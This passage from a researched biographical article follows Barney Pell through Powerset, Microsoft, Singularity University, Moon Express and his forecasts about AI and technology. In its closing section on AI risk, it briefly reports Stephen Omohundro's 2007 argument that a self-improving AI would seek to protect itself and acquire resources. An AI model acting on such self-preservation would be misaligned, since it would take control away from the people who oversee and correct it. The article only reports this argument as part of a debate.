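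But the extraction made mistakes. In *Scott Prevost explains Powerset's approach to semantic search*, Udell (2008) looked up his own name and got two facts. The first, that he wrote the book *Practical Internet Groupware*, was correct, but the second was that he wrote "advisor". Powerset could also miss relevant pages. In *Taking Powerset for a spin*, Dignan searched for Greece in the Second World War, and Google's top results included two Wikipedia articles that Powerset had not shown him. These were informal tests with a few queries each, and nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison on a large set of questions.

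Some critics doubted that better parsing would help much even if it worked. Danny Sullivan, who reviewed Powerset for Search Engine Land, liked the list of wrestlers Hulk Hogan had defeated but did not trust it to be complete, and noted that Wikipedia's human editors already summarised Henry VIII well in their opening paragraph. The Google Cache objected that parsing a page does not establish whether it is important or trustworthy, which Google judged from the links between pages. Johnson wrote in reply that he would be happy if, for now, people used Powerset as a better way to read Wikipedia.

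Another exchange followed on the linguistics blog Language Log, in *Powerset bought by Microsoft* (2008). A reader asked how the software distinguished fact from fancy in Wikipedia, and Livia Polanyi of Powerset answered, "we don't". She said Powerset was a search engine, not a question-answering system, so a fanciful result could still be relevant. That was a reasonable defence of a search engine, but Powerset had invited people to ask questions and displayed its extracted statements under the name Factz.

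### The sale to Microsoft

Microsoft announced on July 1, 2008 that it would buy Powerset, and completed the purchase a month later. In *Powerset joins Live Search*, Satya Nadella, then head of Microsoft's search business, wrote that the company was buying Powerset first and foremost for its people, and called Pell "a visionary and incredible evangelist". He wrote that about a third of searches failed to produce an answer on the first search and first click, partly because search engines did not recognise related words such as "shrub" and "tree". The Powerset team would stay in San Francisco and work on these problems for Live Search, Microsoft's search engine at the time.

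Nadella did not disclose the price. A few days before the announcement, the Los Angeles Times had reported a rumour of $100 million or more, and VentureBeat's *Microsoft to buy semantic search engine Powerset for 100m plus* put the figure slightly above $100 million. That would be more than twice Powerset's 2006 valuation but, according to VentureBeat, less than investors had hoped for. VentureBeat also reported that Powerset was spending its cash quickly and that its technology had taken longer to develop than expected. Pell was believed to own about a third of the company.

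### Bing and the Cortana claim

Before Microsoft replaced Live Search with Bing in June 2009, Powerset had contributed direct answers from Freebase and better page descriptions to Live Search. Its most visible contribution to Bing was a reference section, which showed Wikipedia articles with added outlines and let people search them by asking questions. Microsoft's *Researching With Bing Reference* gave the familiar example of "who did Texaco acquire" and "who acquired Texaco", which produce different results.

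These were useful features, but Microsoft did not rebuild its search engine around Powerset's method. OStatic's *Powerset, Leveraging Open Source Hadoop, Powers Microsoft's Bing* (2009) cited a report by The Register that the technology played only a small part in Bing. In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2009) credited another purchase, the airfare predictor Farecast, for part of Bing's travel service and did not mention Powerset. Powerset also developed HBase, an open-source database, to handle its enormous index, and its engineers kept contributing to HBase after the sale. According to the former employee, specialists in large-scale computing respected that work, even though language researchers were cynical about the search technology.

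Pell stayed at Microsoft until August 2011. According to a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, he was search strategist and chief architect for local and mobile search at Bing. According to a biographical note on the website of Constellation Research, a technology research firm, he also led Microsoft's long-range plan for semantics and knowledge and co-founded Cortana, the company's voice assistant.

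Other accounts of Cortana's origins do not support the last claim. In Microsoft's *Anticipating More from Cortana*, Larry Heck says he was working on a vision for personal assistants in Bing's research and development team when Zig Serafin, who was in charge of uniting Microsoft's speech work, recruited him as chief scientist. By his account, the two then planned what became Cortana. An entry from the Swiss university EPFL also dates the project to 2009 and credits Serafin and Heck with its vision and long-range plan. Pell worked at Bing in those years and may well have contributed to the early discussions, but neither account mentions him. Microsoft first showed Cortana publicly in April 2014, almost three years after he left.

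### The same aim by another method

Large language models later made it normal to ask a computer a question in ordinary language and get a written answer. They learn from text instead of relying on a grammar written by linguists. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. In doing so, it learns much of what Powerset tried to supply through rules, including how to tell who bought whom. Marissa Mayer, then a vice president at Google, had argued for something closer to this approach in an interview that ABC News quoted at Powerset's launch. She said that with enough data a search engine could seem intelligent through "brute force". As an example, she said Google interpreted "GM" as General Motors but "GM foods" as genetically modified foods, without analyzing meaning.

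Microsoft made the same change in its own products, announcing in 2023 that Windows Copilot and Bing Chat, both built on language models, would replace the Cortana app on Windows. Google opened AI Mode to everyone in the United States in May 2025. AI Mode breaks a question into several searches, runs them at once and writes an answer with links to web pages. Powerset did its heavy analysis in advance so that each question needed little computation, whereas a language model needs a lot of computation for training and again for every answer. Language models also still make things up. Powerset's errors were easier to check, because a user could click on one of its Factz and see the sentence it came from.

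## Singularity University, later ventures and public views on AI

In September 2007, the month Powerset opened its test site, Pell spoke about AGI at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. The organiser was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that studied how to make advanced AI safe and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, the institute's director, Emerson (2007), announced 17 speakers and a $50 ticket price, kept low to attract a large audience. The host was Peter Thiel, whose Founders Fund had invested in Powerset. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, a report for Reason magazine, put attendance at about 600.

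### How AGI might find funding

Pell called his talk "Pathways to Advanced General Intelligence: Architecture, Development, and Funding". A Hebrew blog post, *העתיד קרוב לליבי* (2007), includes it in a list of links to recordings from the Summit. The engineer and activist Anne Corwin describes the talk at length in *More on the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007), but she mixes his points with her own reactions, and it is not always clear which of them supplied an example.

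Pell began the talk by explaining why companies had little incentive to fund AGI research. It had produced almost nothing, and paying for more would be a large risk for an uncertain return. Narrow AI often worked very well. IBM's Deep Blue played excellent chess, though it could not learn any other game. Most companies sell one product or a few related ones, so narrow AI might be all they ever need. Pell concluded that they had every reason to prefer "incremental research and low-hanging fruit".

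He expected this to change in markets where generality became "essential to product value", meaning that customers would not want the product without it. One such market was military systems. Pell pointed out that "the rules of combat change all the time", so an autonomous machine would have to recognise new rules and respond to them. This is close to the problem he had set in Metagame, but with much more at stake. Corwin remarked that whether humanity would benefit was another discussion. Pell's other markets were video games and virtual worlds, where he thought AI was starting to matter more than graphics, and search and conversation in ordinary language. His example of the last was his own company, Powerset.

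An audience member asked whether speech would eventually replace text on computers. Pell doubted it because a listener has to take in speech in order, which makes it much slower to search than text.

His argument about money was half right. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies have spent enormous sums on general models, and customers pay for them largely because one model can translate, write programs and answer questions. Language was the most important market. But the early money did not come from companies whose products needed generality. DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI in 2010 with no product to sell, and they used that year's Singularity Summit to approach Thiel, whose fund became an early investor. DeepMind did begin with video games, but it used them to train and test its programs, not to sell better games.

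### The high school marker

Pell proposed a marker of significant progress, an AI able to do the kinds of jobs that high school students usually get, rather than beginning with a definition of intelligence. He also showed a chart of possible minds, with one axis for architecture, or how a mind is built, and the other for development, or how it comes to know things. Human babies were at one extreme, and advanced computers that resembled people in neither respect were at the other. The next speaker, Sam Adams of IBM, thought the only known route was the human one, and described a project to raise an artificial mind to about the level of a three-year-old.

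According to Corwin, Pell reported a consensus in the AI research community that an AI meeting his marker would probably exist within 100 years. She wondered who belonged to this community. In a poll at a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, about 41% of respondents had said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% had said it would take more than 50 years. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a harder test than doing a teenager's job, so the poll doesn't refute Pell, but it casts doubt on the consensus he reported.

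A forecaster who allows 100 years also commits to very little. Pell's limit was compatible with two much shorter forecasts that Bailey reported from the same Summit. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted AI before 2030. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, said it would almost certainly take less than ten years and quite likely less than five, which was wrong by any demanding definition of AI.

More fundamentally, Corwin doubted the idea of general intelligence. People specialise as they grow up, even though they call themselves generalists, and they find some tasks far easier than others. Most people can tell red from blue at a glance, for instance, but very few can name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. She suspected that what people call "general" is mostly what they can understand. Pell's marker partly avoids this objection because it is based on jobs and does not define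 intelligence.

By 2026, AI had gone well past the marker in work done at a screen. Language models write software and draft contracts, work that few employers would give a sixteen-year-old. But American high school students mostly work in restaurants, shops and other people's homes, where AI has progressed more slowly. In August 2025 the restaurant chain Taco Bell, which had installed AI voice ordering at more than 500 drive-throughs, said it was reconsidering where to use it. Customers had complained of errors and played pranks, such as ordering 18,000 cups of water. That October the robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for household chores, and offered a human operator who could steer it remotely through tasks it had not learned. Both products may have improved since, but the marker is still harder to reach than it sounds because it combines physical work with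 quick learning. A teenager can move from the till to the stockroom after a few minutes of explanation.

### Singularity University

A year after the Summit, on September 20, 2008, a group met at NASA's Ames Research Center, where Pell had worked until 2005, to found Singularity University. According to Scientific American's *Singularity University*, the idea came from Peter Diamandis, a promoter of private spaceflight who had been reading Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Diamandis and Kurzweil announced the university in February 2009. They modelled it on the International Space University, which Diamandis had helped to start in 1987. Google was Singularity University's first corporate sponsor.

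The university rented space in the research park at Ames and planned to open that June. It offered a nine-week graduate-level summer course for $25,000, a three-day programme for chief executives and a ten-day one for managers. SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009) lists ten fields in the curriculum, including AI and robotics; biotechnology; energy; finance; forecasting; and policy, law and ethics. Students were supposed to learn a little of each and look for opportunities where the technologies overlapped.

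The announcement of Singularity University's launch named Pete Worden, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center, as one of the founders. In a clarification to its press release, NASA (2009) explained that Worden had hosted the founding conference and given advice, but that neither he nor any other NASA employee helped to run the university or had a financial interest in it. NASA staff could lecture there or enrol as students.

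Pell was an associate founder, a title the university gave to people who had contributed "philanthropic capital, time and key relationships". An archived encyclopedia entry, *Singularity University*, lists a dozen other associate founders, among them the television executive Moses Znaimer and Rob Nail, who became chief executive in 2011. The announcements do not include the amounts given. The Org, a site that compiles career profiles, lists the university among the organisations Pell co-founded, which suggests a larger role than his title does.

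He was also a trustee for a time, according to his profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy and a speaker biography from SVOD, a start-up conference. Neither describes what he did as a trustee. Both are undated, but they also list him as chairman of a parking company he co-founded later, so he was probably on the board in the mid-2010s.

### Criticism of the university

The university's central premise was that many technologies improve exponentially, multiplying by a similar factor in each period instead of growing by a similar amount. At the 2007 Summit, Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had questioned how generally this held. He agreed that computing had outrun old forecasts, but pointed out that the world economy had grown at a fairly steady 1.6% a year over the past century and that life expectancy wasn't accelerating either. Kurzweil replied that he was mainly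 talking about information technology, and that economic statistics miss improvements in quality. Bailey's report gives the example of an Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory, which cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 money, whereas a new iMac cost $1,149.

That is a good answer for computers but a less convincing one for the university's larger promise. Kurzweil said at the launch that only these accelerating technologies could meet challenges "ranging from energy and the environment, to disease and poverty". Faster computers help with all of these, but a new drug still needs years of trials in patients, and poverty depends on politics as well as technology.

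Other complaints were about the organisation itself. Despite its name, it has never been an accredited university. In 2012 it began converting from a non-profit into a company, and Google later ended a grant of $1.5 million a year. Singularity University now describes itself as a California benefit corporation, a company that commits to a public benefit as well as to profit. It gets its money from partners, memberships, courses and events.

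The most damaging episode came in 2021, when COVID-19 spread at a conference Diamandis held in California. According to *Singularity Group*, a more recent encyclopedia entry, MIT Technology Review then reported that he had tried to sell "fraudulent" treatments to attendees, and that a Stanford professor of law and medicine called them "quackery". Diamandis publicly acknowledged that he had been wrong to think he could create a safe bubble for the event. The entry does not connect Pell with any of this.

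Singularity University still appeared to be active in June 2026. Its *Help Center* had sections on an executive programme, local chapters and a programme for start-ups, but none on the nine-week graduate course the university had opened with.

### Moon Express

Pell returned to autonomous spacecraft with his next large venture, Moon Express, which he founded in 2010 with Robert Richards, one of Singularity University's founders, and the entrepreneur Naveen Jain. Pell was vice chairman and chief strategy officer. The company planned to build robotic landers, deliver other people's equipment to the Moon and eventually mine the Moon itself. In a 2012 interview Pell argued that the Moon would soon be worth exploiting commercially for materials such as platinum and water.

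Moon Express initially hoped to earn money from a NASA contract and the Google Lunar X Prize. The contract was worth up to $10 million for data from a landing. The prize, run by the foundation that Diamandis chaired, offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land on the Moon, travel 500 metres across it and send back pictures. In 2015 the company won a $1 million interim award for its landing system, and in 2016 it became the first private company to get US government permission for a mission beyond Earth orbit.

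Moon Express never launched a spacecraft. The prize expired in March 2018 with no winner, after the organisers had extended the deadline several times. That November NASA included Moon Express among nine companies that could compete to carry its instruments to the Moon, but it never flew under that programme. Two of the other companies did. Intuitive Machines landed a spacecraft in February 2024, although it tipped over, and Firefly Aerospace landed one upright in March 2025. Their success suggests that private landings were a realistic aim and that Moon Express was too optimistic about how soon it could land. Nobody has yet mined platinum or water on the Moon. Pell's profile at the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme that began at the University of Toronto, lists him as "previously" a co-founder, which implies that he no longer has a role in the company.

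### LocoMobi, investing and recent roles

Pell co-founded and chaired LocoMobi, which sold cloud software and AI to car parks. In 2014 it won a start-up award from TiE, a network of entrepreneurs. Pell also founded Decision Theory, which advised companies on AI and invested in them.

Since leaving Microsoft, Pell has been more active as an investor than as a founder. According to the Cambridge profile, he has invested in, advised or sat on the boards of more than 20 start-ups and non-profits. A later profile from the Creative Destruction Lab puts his investments at more than 200. One of the companies was CrowdFlower, later called Figure Eight, which organised people to label the examples that machine-learning programs learn from. Pell chaired its scientific advisory board.

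His current jobs are harder to establish, because the biographies that list them are undated. Constellation Research lists him as a venture partner at Radical Ventures, which invests in AI companies, an adviser to the investment firm EQT, a lecturer on AI at Stanford's business school, and chief scientist and head of AI at a company called Magic. According to The Org, he helped turn Magic into a "hybrid human-AI system". Constellation's biography and SVOD's probably derive from the same text, because both misname the Creative Destruction Lab as the "Creative Disruption Lab". His fellowship at that lab is the best-supported role, because the lab itself lists him at its Paris and Toronto sites and in a group for companies that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

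### The 2014 forecasts

In May 2014 the technology site Recode published Pell's essay "Transcending Artificial Intelligence: Part 1". In it he predicted "even-better-than-human prosthetics and high-quality tissue engineering" (growing replacement tissue from cells) within 10 years. Within 20 to 30 years, he expected brain-machine interfaces that would let people communicate as though they had "hangouts" (Google's video-chat service at the time) in their minds.

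The 10-year forecasts came due in May 2024. Artificial limbs have improved a great deal, but most still aim to restore what a person has lost. In July 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a powered knee anchored to the thigh bone and connected to the user's muscles. Its users climbed stairs and stepped over obstacles better than users of ordinary prostheses, but not better than people with natural legs. Running blades are a partial exception. In 2020 an international court ruled that the sprinter Blake Leeper could not race on his blades against athletes with natural legs, because the blades made him taller than he would otherwise have been and gave him an advantage over 400 metres. Such blades are good for running but awkward for standing still, so Pell was right only about narrow uses.

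Tissue engineering came closer. The US Food and Drug Administration approved a lab-grown skin product for severe burns in 2021 and, in December 2024, seven months after Pell's deadline, Symvess, an artificial blood vessel for people with injured limbs. The manufacturer grows human cells on a scaffold until they form a tube, then washes the cells out so that the patient's immune system will not attack it. The agency attached its strongest type of warning because some of the vessels had failed. Whole organs remain much harder to grow. In 2025 surgeons began a clinical trial of kidneys from genetically modified pigs, which would be of little use if surgeons could grow human kidneys. Pell could claim success with skin and blood vessels because "high-quality" is vague, but a reader in 2014 would probably have expected more.

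His forecast for brain-machine interfaces was for 2034 at the earliest. In June 2025 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man who had lost intelligible speech to a nerve disease. Electrodes in his brain picked up his attempts to talk, and a computer turned them into a synthetic voice within about a fortieth of a second. Listeners understood nearly 60% of the words. This achieves half of what Pell described, because the speech comes directly from one person's brain but the other person still hears it in the ordinary way. Researchers have made much less progress on the separate problem of sending a sentence directly into someone's brain.

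### AI risk

Pell does not appear to have published a position on how dangerous advanced AI might be, on regulation, or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The closest he came was in 2007, when he explained why he supported the Singularity Institute. According to Corwin, Pell thought it might be impossible to predict when "profound change" from AI and other technologies would begin, so people should discuss it sooner rather than later. He added that in the future "people will thank futurists". Corwin was not sure they would, given futurists' mixed record.

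This is a reason for talking about advanced AI, but it doesn't show what Pell thought people should conclude. The institute had firm views about the dangers, but its Summit included speakers who disagreed. Voss told the audience that AI could eliminate poverty and help people make better moral choices. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would try to protect itself and acquire resources, and could compete dangerously with humans. Pell joined a panel with Adams and Wendell Wallach, who wrote about machine morality. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, Singularity University later helped to produce the conference, but this does not show what its associate founders believed, just as a place on the programme does not show what a speaker believed.
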